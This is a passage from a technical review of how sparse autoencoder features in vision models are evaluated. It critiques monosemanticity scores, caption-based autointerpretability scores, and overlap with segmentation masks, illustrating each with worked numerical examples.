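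Changing the reference encoder affects the ranking of features less than their scores. In the user study, CLIP agreed with the raters about as often as DINOv2 did, within six percentage points at every size of score difference. However, agreement reached 93% at a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 in CLIP's scores, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 in DINOv2's. It is therefore fairly safe to compare features under one encoder, but not to compare scores from papers that used different encoders.

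The choice of encoder also affects which images count as similar, and rescaling doesn't correct for this. An encoder that groups photographs by their main object will give a zebra and a striped awning a low similarity, so a good feature for stripes will get a low score. This may be one reason why SAEs on the middle layers of CLIP score much lower than those on later layers. At ×4, the average BatchTopK feature scores 0.04 in layer 11 and 0.20 in layer 22.

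### Overlap between sets of active features

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs no reference encoder. It follows the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects by the properties they share and the properties that only one of them has. Here the properties are the SAE's own features. A feature counts as active on an image if its strength exceeds its average over the training data, so each image $n$ has a set $B_n$ of active features. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) of a feature is the average overlap

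$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

over pairs of images on which the feature is active. If one image activates features for hen, straw, grass and red, and another activates hen, straw and fence, they share two features out of five and the overlap is 0.4. Tversky's general formula can weight the unshared properties differently for the two objects, but Filus and Pokuciński weight them equally.

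TMS and MS ranked features similarly in SAEs trained on DINOv3, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński take the weaker agreement for CLIP as a sign that anisotropy distorts MS. It could equally mean that TMS measures something else, and there is reason to think it does.

A feature can score well because it fires in a consistent setting, even if it has no single meaning. The argument for the score is that a feature for bird wings will tend to fire together with features for beaks and feathers, but that reflects where wings occur. Suppose that every image activates ten features. A hen feature fires on hens in kitchens, gardens and snow, and two of its images typically share only "hen" and one other feature, an overlap of 2/18 ≈ 0.11. Another feature fires on hens and tractors but always in farmyards. Two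 of its images share the feature itself along with straw, mud, fence and barn, an overlap of 5/15 ≈ 0.33, so this polysemantic feature scores three times as high as the hen feature.

The gem collages of the identifiability benchmark would show the same weakness, because their objects have no settings. Suppose a set has 20 gems and each gem has its own perfect feature. Two collages with a ruby would have, on average, half a gem in common besides the ruby, so every feature would score about 0.24. But an SAE that sorted the collages into arbitrary groups and gave each group four features of its own would score 1 on every feature. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge the danger of features that merely fire together. They recommend checking how much the base model's vectors vary within a feature's set of images, but this check relies on the geometry that the score was meant to avoid.

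The number of active features also affects the score directly. Two images in a feature's set always share at least that feature, so if each image has at most $K$ active features, their overlap is at least $1/(2K-1)$. This minimum is 0.053 for $K = 10$ and 0.008 for $K = 64$, which partly explains why TopK SAEs with $K = 10$ score highest.

In their most practical test, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear probe to recognise the 100 classes from the SAE's features, switched off the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy the class lost. SAEs with higher average scores lost more when one feature was removed:

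| Correlation with lost accuracy | DINOv3 | CLIP | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMS, one feature removed | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| MS, one feature removed | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| TMS, 32 features removed | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| MS, 32 features removed | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

TMS does better on CLIP and MS on DINOv3, with mixed results on BLIP2. Each correlation is computed over 18 SAEs that differ in $K$, which makes it harder to interpret. Switching off one of ten active features removes more of an image's code than switching off one of 64, so the loss of accuracy may vary with $K$ in the same way as the scores do.

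### Predicting a feature from its description

Even when a feature's images are similar, a viewer may not be able to say what the feature responds to. Chiaburu and colleagues test for this with the autointerpretability score (AIS), which they adapted from research on language models.

They train the SAE on patch vectors and average each feature's strengths over a grid of 4 × 4 cells. Scoring a feature then takes four steps.

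1. LLaVA describes each cell of an image in words, with a prompt that asks for textures, shapes and colours.
2. The language model Gemma receives the captions for five of the ten images that activate the feature most, with the feature's strength in each cell as a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what the feature detects.
3. Gemma receives this sentence with the captions for ten new images, the other five top images and five random ones, and predicts the strength in all 160 cells.
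4. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true strengths.

The correlation is 0.85 for four cells with true strengths of 10, 6, 0 and 0 and predictions of 8, 8, 0 and 4. Doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation ignores scale. In one published example, Gemma described a feature as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures and veins of leaves and grass, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76.

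As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, which reduced the average for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry information about the features. A larger language model didn't help much. On the same SAE, versions of Gemma with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33.

### A survey with two features

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 21 people the same task as Gemma. They excluded five whose descriptions were missing or very vague, leaving 16. The participants saw the images themselves, with the strengths printed on the cells as low, medium or high. They wrote the concept, then marked the 16 cells of each new image. The task took 25 minutes on average, so the survey covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

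Six of the 20 images to be marked had a true strength of zero in every cell, which leaves the correlation undefined. On the other 14, Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did, with a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The interval is wide, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

Even a correlation at the upper end of the interval would not show that features with a high AIS are clearer to people, because the survey compares images and a benchmark has to compare features. Both Gemma and the participants did better on water than on branches, and that difference alone could produce some of the correlation. The interval is also calculated as if the 14 images were independent, although they come from two features. A test that compares features would need a few dozen of them with a wide spread of scores, as in the study by Pach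 and colleagues.

Gemma beat the average participant on both features, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Chiaburu and colleagues count this in favour of their method. It also means the score doesn't measure how well people understand a feature, since a program that reads captions can do better than people who look at the pictures. Most participants named the concept correctly but had trouble grading the strengths, so a good part of the score reflects skill at grading.

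### Why the established metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then computed seven measures for 27 SAEs, covering three types of SAE, three vision models and three image datasets. Besides AIS and MS, they included reconstruction quality, sparsity, coherence, the distance from each atom to the nearest real activation, and connectivity, which is the share of feature pairs that fire together on at least one image. Only three pairs of measures correlated beyond ±0.6, and none of these involved AIS or MS. Two of the three correlations went against expectations. For example, sparser SAEs had more coherent dictionaries, although atoms should be nearly perpendicular under the linear representation hypothesis. They conclude that no single measure without a reference to true concepts is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

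The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Their formula for MS divides by $n(n-1)$, the number of ordered pairs of images, whereas Pach and colleagues divide by the total weight. (The preprint by Pach and colleagues also prints $n(n-1)$, but its tables contain scores of 1.00, which that formula could give only if all the images were alike and activated the feature fully.) Dividing by the number of pairs turns the score into a measure of how often a feature fires. A feature that fires at full strength on 1% of the images, all identical, would score about 0.0001, while a neuron at half strength on nearly every image would score about a quarter of the mean similarity between images.

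The published values behave as this predicts:

| SAE | Features active | MS with this denominator | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.003 to 0.106 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 0.0004 to 0.015 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

For every combination of vision model and image collection, the SAE with the most active features has the highest MS and the one with the fewest has the lowest. The denominator also explains why DINOv2's raw neurons scored higher than SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found. The reference encoder affects MS too. Chiaburu and colleagues used a different one for each vision model, and the SAEs measured with DINOv2 as the reference always score lowest, whatever their type. So we can't infer from the lack of correlation between AIS and MS how AIS relates to the score that the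 user study validated.

Connectivity was exactly 1 for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly have correlated with anything. The SAEs are also unusual in how many features they use at once. Of the 12,288 features in each SAE, the ReLU type uses about 6,000 for every patch and the TopK type about 2,500, whereas Pach and colleagues allowed 20 per image.

The ReLU SAEs may have barely learned a dictionary. Their coherence is 0.3146 on all three image collections for DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three for both ViT and SigLIP. Training on different data should not produce the same value to four decimals, but the values would match if the two closest atoms had stayed at their random starting positions. The closest pair among 12,288 random directions would have a cosine of roughly that size. If these dictionaries are close to random, the fact that they score higher than the TopK SAEs in all nine comparisons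 casts doubt on AIS. Scoring an untrained SAE of each type in the same way would show how much of an AIS of 0.35 comes from training.

### What makes a description faithful

A low AIS might result from a poor description rather than a poor feature. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop paper from Microsoft Research, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied how a model arrives at its description. They showed GPT-4.1 images without captions, some that activate the feature and some that don't. GPT-4.1 wrote a description and then used it to sort up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature. They measured the description's quality by the F1 score of this sorting, where guessing gives 50%.

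They worked with image-level features from computer-generated faces, microscope images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs.

| F1 in % | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 24 examples | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Images arranged in two grids | 59.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| Images shown one by one | 56.1 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Only the most active images | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
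| Best threshold for choosing images | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| No contrasting images | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random contrasting images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated contrasting images | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

More examples helped on all three image collections, but the effects of the other choices depended on the images. Faces line up with one another, so a grid makes a difference in the eyebrows easy to see, and an image generator can produce the same face without a concept such as glasses. Generated contrasts made results worse for satellite photographs, where it is unclear what an image of open water should look like without the water. Real photographs chosen as near neighbours did worse than random ones on all three collections, probably because natural images that differ in only one concept are rare.

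Nearly everyone explains features using the images that activate them most. For tissue and satellite images, descriptions based on these examples scored about six points lower than descriptions based on examples from roughly the upper half of the activation range. One tissue feature represents pale staining but activates most strongly on empty slides, which are as pale as possible but contain no tissue. The survey by Chiaburu and colleagues and the image grids that Pach and colleagues showed their raters both used examples from the top of the range.

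Meissen and colleagues also tested the method on known concepts by training linear probes for labelled face attributes and treating each probe as an unknown feature. GPT-4.1's descriptions reached an F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true labels, so the method comes close to finding the name when a direction corresponds to a nameable attribute. The SAE features of the same faces reached at most 67.2%. Some of that gap may come from the cut-off, because a probe counted as active above the threshold that gave the best F1, whereas an SAE feature counted as active at any strength above zero. The rest suggests that many SAE features have no short name that fits them well.

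### What captions and raters can recognise

The caption-based score, AIS, has not been tested with known attributes. Shuffling the captions gives a baseline for AIS when the information is missing, but there is no measure of how high it can go for a feature with a perfectly clear meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that errors by the captioner, the describer and the predictor all lower the score, so a low value can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

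One limit is the coarseness of the grid. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each of the 16 cells is 56 pixels wide and covers 16 of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches. Features for a bird's beak, its eye and its whole head may all be strongest in the same cell, whose caption mentions a bird's head. One description then predicts all three about equally well. Smaller cells would separate them but would contain too few pixels to caption well.

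Captions of isolated cells also omit the information a patch vector carries about its surroundings. For example, Fel and colleagues found a feature for dogs' shadows in DINOv2. A captioner given only the cell will describe a dark area on grass, and neither Gemma nor a person reading the captions could tell a dog's shadow from a bench's. The feature would get a low score, although anyone who saw the whole photograph would recognise it. Showing whole images to a model that accepts them, as Meissen and colleagues do, avoids this loss.

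People can recognise a texture, a face or a style of lighting that they would struggle to describe, so a feature for one of these might do well in a study of image grids and badly under AIS. The reverse also happens. "Hypochromasia", the medical term for pale staining, is a good description for a pathologist or GPT-4.1, but most annotators on Mechanical Turk would not understand it. Whether a feature is recognisable therefore depends on the observer. A language model has a larger vocabulary than most people but, in the caption-based version of AIS, cannot see the image.

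In both studies, the same model can also both write a description and interpret it. GPT-4.1 judged descriptions that it had mostly written itself, and Gemma made predictions from its own descriptions. If a model uses a phrase in a slightly unusual sense, it will probably read it in that sense too, so a description that would mislead a person could still score well. Meissen and colleagues partly checked for this by having a second model, Qwen3-VL, write descriptions for GPT-4.1 to judge, and these scored about as well on the faces. A stronger check would be to give people the descriptions and the new images, and count how often they sort the images correctly.

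## Comparing activation maps with segmentation masks

The images that activate a feature most strongly may all show hens even if the feature fires on the straw around them. To check where it fires, researchers compare its activation map with segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object or part. This comparison is older than sparse autoencoders and began with neurons in convolutional networks.

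### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron, or unit, as a detector for one visual concept. They assembled Broden, an image collection with more than a thousand labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly with pixel-level masks. Scoring a unit takes four steps.

1. Record the unit's strength at every position of every image, and choose the threshold $T_k$ that it exceeds at 0.5% of positions.
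2. Enlarge each coarse map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, which makes the values change gradually from the centre of one position to the next.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map is at least $T_k$. Call this region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
4. For each label $c$ with mask $L_c(x)$, add up the shared pixels over all images and divide by the pixels that either region covers:

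$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. A unit whose IoU exceeds 0.04 counts as a detector and takes the name of the label with the highest IoU. A layer's interpretability is the number of different labels for which it has a detector.

The threshold rule is part of the reason for a cut-off as low as 0.04. A unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels can cover only a small part of a common concept. If the concept fills 10% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, and if it fills more than 12.5%, the IoU can't reach 0.04. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour fills 9% of the pixels, and even a unit that fires only on that colour can reach only about 0.055.

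Bau and colleagues checked the names with raters on Mechanical Turk, using AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Fewer names were accepted there because Broden has too few labels for the simple patterns found in that layer. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that any unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person.

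They also randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly, but the number of different detectors fell by 80%. The score therefore depends on the choice of directions, so it makes sense to apply it to an SAE, which provides a new set of them.

Research on vision SAEs still measures overlap with masks but has changed most other parts of the method. Features no longer have to be named after the mask labels. *CFM*, a "concept foundation model" built from a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP, names features by comparing each one's direction with CLIP's vectors for tens of thousands of words and expressions. Researchers now usually report an average of the best scores instead of the number of units above a cut-off. Mencattini and colleagues, for example, use masks from ADE20K, one of the collections that went into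 Broden, and divide each class's best F1 by the F1 of a linear probe.

### From neurons to SAE features

For an SAE on patch vectors, the activation map already exists. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 14-pixel patches has 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Suppose that a hen covers 40 of them and that a feature fires on 30, of which 24 lie on the hen. Together the two regions cover 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 patches, so

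$$\text{IoU} = \frac{24}{46} \approx 0.52, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 24}{40 + 30} \approx 0.69 .$$

These numbers depend on how strong an activation must be to count. The same feature might give the following results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Patches firing | On the hen | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
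| High | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The high-threshold map looks most convincing in a figure because every highlighted patch is on the hen, but it has the lowest score.

Network Dissection's threshold rule fails on sparse features. It sets the threshold at the strength a feature exceeds on 0.5% of patches. The SAE in *CFM* has 8,192 features, of which an average of 12 are active on each patch, so a typical feature fires on about 0.15% of patches and no such threshold exists. The nearest substitute, the 99.5th percentile, is zero. Step 3 then marks every pixel of every image, since no SAE strength is below zero.

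Researchers can instead count any strength above zero as active, or tune a threshold for each pair of feature and label. *CFM* estimates a threshold that reproduces the sparsity seen during training. Tuning on the scored images raises every score, as in the collage benchmark, so it is safer to tune on separate images.

### Interpolation, small objects and rare classes

Interpolating an activation map to match a mask can enlarge a feature's region. The interpolated map of a single active patch falls to zero only at the centres of the neighbouring patches, so if every positive value counts, the region covers four times the patch's area. A block of 5 × 5 patches grows to 6 × 6, which lowers a perfect feature's IoU from 1 to 25/36 ≈ 0.69 if the object exactly fills the original block. A threshold at half the feature's strength restores the block's edges and only rounds its corners, giving an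 IoU of 0.98, but it shrinks a single active patch to 61% of its original area.

The same error lowers IoU more for small objects. If a feature covers an object completely but also activates on two patches outside it, the IoU is 40/42 ≈ 0.95 for an object of 40 patches and 4/6 ≈ 0.67 for an object of four.

The method of combining images determines how much small objects count. Suppose the feature finds 32 of the 40 patches covering a hen in one photograph, misses all four patches covering a distant hen in another, and has no false alarms in either. Adding up all the patches first, as Network Dissection does with pixels, gives a score of 32/44 ≈ 0.73. Averaging the two images' scores of 0.8 and 0 gives 0.40.

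False alarms on images without a class lower its IoU more when the class is rare. For example, a feature might cover every hen perfectly, at 40 patches per hen, but also fire on two patches of every image without one. If 50 of 100 images contain a hen, the feature's IoU is 2,000/2,100 ≈ 0.95. If only one does, the IoU is 40/238 ≈ 0.17, although the feature behaves in the same way. Scoring only the images that contain a hen gives an IoU of 1 in both cases, but ignores the false alarms.

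### The ceiling for thin objects

A patch-level feature can't mark a region narrower than a patch. If a lamp post 4 pixels wide runs down a single column of 14-pixel patches, the best possible feature fires only on that column, and its IoU against the pixel mask is 4/14 ≈ 0.29. If the post is centred on the border between two columns, the best possible IoU is 4/28 ≈ 0.14.

Compact objects also score lower when they don't line up with the patch grid. A square 28 pixels wide, aligned with the patches, fills four of them exactly and allows an IoU of 1. If it shifts by half a patch in both directions, it touches nine patches but fills only the middle one. The best set of patches is then the middle one and its four direct neighbours, with an IoU of 0.50. For small objects, the score may therefore depend more on the object's position relative to the grid than on the SAE.

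One way round this is to convert the masks into patch labels. If a patch counts as "post" when any of its pixels does, the feature can score 1. If more than half the pixels must belong to the post, no patch gets that label. Two studies that use the same images and masks can therefore test features differently if their labeling rules differ.

Enlarging the image before it enters the vision model raises the limit more reliably than interpolation does. At twice the size, the post is 8 pixels wide and the limit rises from 0.29 to 0.57. Interpolation with a threshold at 86% of the feature's strength narrows the active column to a strip 4 pixels wide, but the strip always runs through the centres of the patches, so it helps only if the post happens to be there.

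*CFM* used the SAE's reconstruction to segment images by text labels, with and without AnyUp, a network that sharpens activation maps to pixel resolution. AnyUp raised the average IoU over eight benchmarks only slightly, from 41.3% to 41.9%. Most of these benchmarks' pixels lie well inside large regions, so the average barely reflects accuracy on thin objects such as lamp posts.

### Locality, consistency and impurity

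The most detailed mask-based scores for a vision SAE come from *CFM*. It smooths CLIP's patch vectors before training the SAE, so that patches that DINO, another vision model, represents similarly get similar vectors. It evaluates the SAE on PartImageNet, which has masks for parts of animals and objects, and COCO-Stuff, which has masks for objects and for materials and surroundings such as grass and sky.

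Locality takes each label in each image, finds the feature with the highest IoU there, and averages these values:

$$\text{Locality} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,\,x}\ \max_{c}\ \text{IoU}_{c,l}(x).$$

Consistency requires the same feature to match a label in different images. For each feature and label, it averages the IoU over the images $I_l^c$ where both occur, and only then picks the best feature:

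$$\text{Consistency} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l}\ \max_{c}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in I_l^c}\ \text{IoU}_{c,l}(x).$$

An example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose three features have these IoUs with the head of a dog:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Feature B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Feature C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

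Locality is 0.5 because every image has a feature that fits the head fairly well, but consistency is 0.23 because that feature differs from image to image.

The third measure, impurity, asks how a feature's activation divides among the labels of an image. If $p_l$ is the share that falls on label $l$, with the background as one of the labels, the impurity in that image is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_l p_l \log p_l ,$$

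which is zero if everything falls on one label. The final score is an average over images and then over features.

The full model scored 44.3% for locality on PartImageNet and 44.5% on COCO-Stuff, but only 15.3% and 13.1% for consistency. Some feature usually fits the part in a given photograph, but hardly any feature fits it across photographs. Impurity was 0.333 and 0.539. With natural logarithms, a feature has these values if it puts about 90% and 77% of its activation, respectively, on one label and the rest on a second.

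### What the three measures miss

Further experiments in *CFM* varied the SAE, with ImageNet as the training data. The table gives the scores on PartImageNet, along with the C²-score, which does not use human labels.

| SAE | Locality | Consistency | Impurity | C²-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, 12 features active | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 | 0.561 |
| Matryoshka, 6 active | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 | 0.570 |
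| Matryoshka, 128 active | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| SAE with an $L_1$ penalty | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 | 0.315 |
| Matryoshka without smoothing | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 | 0.442 |

Locality is the least reliable metric in the table. It rises as more features become active, probably because each image then has more candidates for the best match. The SAE with an $L_1$ penalty beats the standard model on locality although its consistency is close to zero, so choosing by locality alone would lead to the wrong SAE.

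Consistency is stricter, but it also ignores some errors. It averages only over images in which the feature fires and the label is present, so it doesn't penalize a feature for missing the part completely in some images or for firing on images that don't contain the part. It also sets no minimum number of images, so a feature that fires on just one photograph of a dog's head, and happens to fit it, can get the best score for that label.

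Low impurity can be weak evidence that an SAE's features match human labels. The SAE without smoothing has the lowest impurity in the table, but its consistency is lower and its average score on the text-label segmentation benchmarks drops from 41.4% to 28.3%. This may be because its features fire on fewer patches of each object. A feature that fires on a single patch is unlikely to cover two labels, so its impurity is low.

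The measure computes entropy separately for each image, so it also misses some polysemantic features. A feature that fires on dogs' heads in some photographs and on car wheels in others has an impurity of zero as long as no photograph shows both. A feature that fires only on the background also has an impurity of zero, whatever it responds to there.

The features in *CFM* did better with human raters than in the comparison with masks. *CFM* showed raters on Mechanical Turk the five top images for each of 908 features, with the active regions highlighted, and asked them to score the images' consistency from 1 to 5. Another 92 questions mixed images and maps from unrelated features as a control. Raters found more than half of the features mostly or completely consistent. This is compatible with a consistency score of 15%, because a person can see that five highlighted regions all lie on beaks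 even if each covers only a third of the beak. The study excluded anyone who scored a control question above 3, which removes careless raters but also some who noticed a real resemblance that arose by chance.

### Replacing the masks with another model

Some good features match no mask because the dataset has no masks for their concepts. *FaCT* (2025) shows features that fire on the same kind of region across many images, although PartImageNet has no label for it. It proposes the C²-score, which credits such features by measuring whether the regions where they fire have consistent DINOv2 vectors. The score therefore relies on DINOv2 instead of human annotations.

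The full *CFM* reached a C²-score of 0.465 on ImageNet, higher than the SAE by Lim and colleagues and similar to an SAE for pooled CLIP vectors. The latter needed a separate attribution method to produce its maps.

The comparison may favour *CFM*, because its smoothing step copies patterns of similarity from DINO, which is closely related to the reference model used for scoring. Removing the step lowers the C²-score from 0.561 to 0.442. Smoothing may have improved the features or just made them more like DINO's. Consistency with human masks also falls without the step, from 15.4% to 11.8%, so agreement between related models doesn't explain all of the improvement. Scoring the same features with an unrelated reference model would show how much it explains.

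### Where the reconstruction is good

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures location differently. Its "concept tokens" learn concepts that the user names in advance, such as beards or eyes, from labels and masks that other models generate. Its "free tokens" learn the rest, as an ordinary SAE would.

They tested the concept tokens on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, using a small ResNet. Let $h$ be the network's activations and $\hat h$ the reconstruction from the concept tokens alone. The localisation ratio divides the error on the background by the error on the face:

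$$\text{LocR} = \frac{\text{MSE}\big((h - \hat h) \odot M_{\text{background}}\big)}{\text{MSE}\big((h - \hat h) \odot M_{\text{face}}\big)} .$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, and multiplying by a mask $M$ sets everything outside the region to zero. All the concepts concern faces, so the tokens should reconstruct the face better than the background, giving a high ratio.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | Concept-SAE | Concept-embedding model |
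|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.472 | 1.019 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.982 |
| 9 | 1.395 | 1.002 |

The concept-embedding model learned whether each concept was present, but not where it was. The difference between it and the concept tokens is clear but expected, since only the concept tokens were trained with masks.

The ratio doesn't show where any one token fires. It would be the same if the token for eyes reconstructed the mouth and the token for mouths reconstructed the eyes. Its baseline is also unclear, because a system that reconstructed nothing would score the background's mean squared activation divided by the face's, which need not be 1. Ding and colleagues leave out the deeper layers because the activations there no longer have a clear location. Most vision SAEs operate on those layers, so the test can't replace an overlap score for them.

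### When the right pixels give the wrong explanation

Even with accurate masks and a high IoU, an activation map shows only where a feature is active. Attention mixes information between patches, so the cause of the activation can be elsewhere in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trace each activation back to the pixels that produced it. They take the feature's activation at one patch and distribute it backwards through the SAE and the transformer, layer by layer, to the input patches. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. One CLIP feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but its activation came from spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image. The feature fired only when both were present. A mask-based test would have matched it to the floor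 or scored it poorly.

To check these maps, they began with a blank image and restored the original patches one at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. The feature recovered its strength faster than when they restored the patches with the strongest activations first. Even features that fire on the right object showed a small advantage for the maps. A blank image with a few patches is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, but this applies to both rankings.

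Han and colleagues then looked through the first 100 features of every layer for ones whose activations and causes lay in different places. They found few before layer 9, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of the 24-layer model. Readers can therefore treat most maps as showing roughly where the causes lie, although this count relies on the researchers' own judgement and covers a small fraction of each dictionary.

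Some of these misplaced activations have a known cause. Large vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few uninformative patches, often in the background. *Beyond Semantics* shows that the positions of these outlier patches, which have unusually long vectors, are almost arbitrary. It takes two overlapping crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch in each direction, so that the shared patches have identical pixels. It compares the crops' attention maps using the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the contents of one map to turn it into the other. In one version of CLIP, attention to the outlier patches moved by 5.4 patches, compared with 2.5 for all the others.

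The same idea gives a score for SAE features. The Contextual Dependency Score takes the five images that activate a feature most, computes the distance between its activation maps in the two crops, and divides by the diagonal of the shared grid:

$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big).$$

For a grid of 14 × 14 patches, the shared part is 13 × 13 and its diagonal $D$ is 18.4 patches. A feature whose map moves by three patches on every image scores 0.16. Most CLIP features have low scores, but separate groups of features have high ones. A high-scoring feature may cover a mask well in one crop and miss it in the other, so its IoU on a single version of each image depends partly on the choice of crop. Computing the IoU on both crops would show this with little extra work.

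A low score doesn't prove that a feature depends on the object under it. A feature that fires on boats, covers them fully and stays in place when the crop shifts may still be a feature for things surrounded by water, because the vectors of the boat's patches also contain information about the sea. In a collection where nearly every boat is afloat, such a feature and a true boat feature have the same activation maps and the same IoU. They differ only on images such as a boat in a car park or a photograph edited to replace the boat with a buoy.

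## Whether a feature covers a whole region or only scattered pieces of it

Overlap scores such as IoU measure how many of an object's patches a feature fires on, but not how those patches are arranged. If a feature fires on 24 of a hen's 40 patches and nowhere else, its IoU is 0.60 whether the 24 patches form the front of the hen or are scattered over it with gaps in between. Mencattini and colleagues call the scattered case spatial fragmentation. Its two signs are holes in a feature's activation map inside the object, and different features activating on neighbouring patches of the same region. The team found such holes in DINOv2 features for water, ceilings and grass. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, where a feature for a park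 bench also fired on patches of grass.

### Why ordinary training allows fragments

Suppose half the patches of a lawn are slightly yellower than the rest, and the two shades alternate. A single "grass" feature reconstructs every patch fairly well. Two features, one for each shade, reconstruct them better, and each patch still needs only one active feature. Training therefore favours the pair, even though neighbouring patches then activate different features. Absorption could similarly leave holes in the region a hen feature covers, if a feature for brown feathers replaces it on the wing patches.

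The loss doesn't penalise this arrangement, because it is a sum over the image's $N$ patches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z_i)\Big).$$

Shuffling the patches along with their codes doesn't change the loss, because the loss is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. A standard SAE usually doesn't receive the layout of the patches anyway. Mencattini and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on batches of 4,096 patches in random order.

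They also note that minimising this loss amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda \sum_i S(z_i)}$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this prior treats the codes of different patches as independent. *Priors in Time* (2025) first made this argument about words in a text, and linked the mistaken assumption of independence to feature splitting.

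Vision models violate the assumption too. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explain more of its activation than the same number of patches picked at random from the same image. Because neighbouring activations are similar, even an ordinary SAE will often give them similar codes. The shuffling argument therefore can't establish how fragmented features are, which has to be measured. It shows only that training puts no pressure on them to cover whole regions.

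### The best feature compared with a linear probe

Mencattini and colleagues start with a score for coverage, which they call normalised F1.

1. Convert the segmentation masks to labels for patches, and count a feature as firing at any strength above zero.
2. For each class, pool the patches of all images that contain it, and compute every feature's F1.
3. Keep the F1 of the best feature.
4. Divide it by the F1 of a linear probe trained on the same vision model's activations.
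5. Average the ratios over the classes on which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6.

If the best grass feature has an F1 of 0.52 and the probe has 0.80, the score for grass is 0.52 / 0.80 = 65%. Dividing by the probe's F1 avoids penalizing the SAE for classes that DINOv2 itself represents poorly.

Step 2 leaves out images without the class, so false alarms in those images don't lower the score. Leaving them out also makes it easier to score well on large classes. If walls fill 40% of the area of the images that contain them, a feature that fires on every patch has an F1 of 0.57, which is 63% of the F1 of a probe at 0.90. Most classes are much smaller, but a method that enlarges activation maps could score higher on the large ones without detecting them any better. The published comparison has no untrained baseline, which would help here.

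### Region coherence on a small grid

Normalised F1, like IoU, does not depend on how a feature's active patches are arranged. Region coherence, which is unrelated to the coherence of a dictionary, uses the whole code instead of a single feature. It measures whether two patches of the same segment have more similar codes than two patches of different segments that are equally far apart. Matching the distances matters because patches of the same segment tend to be close together, and close patches are similar anyway.

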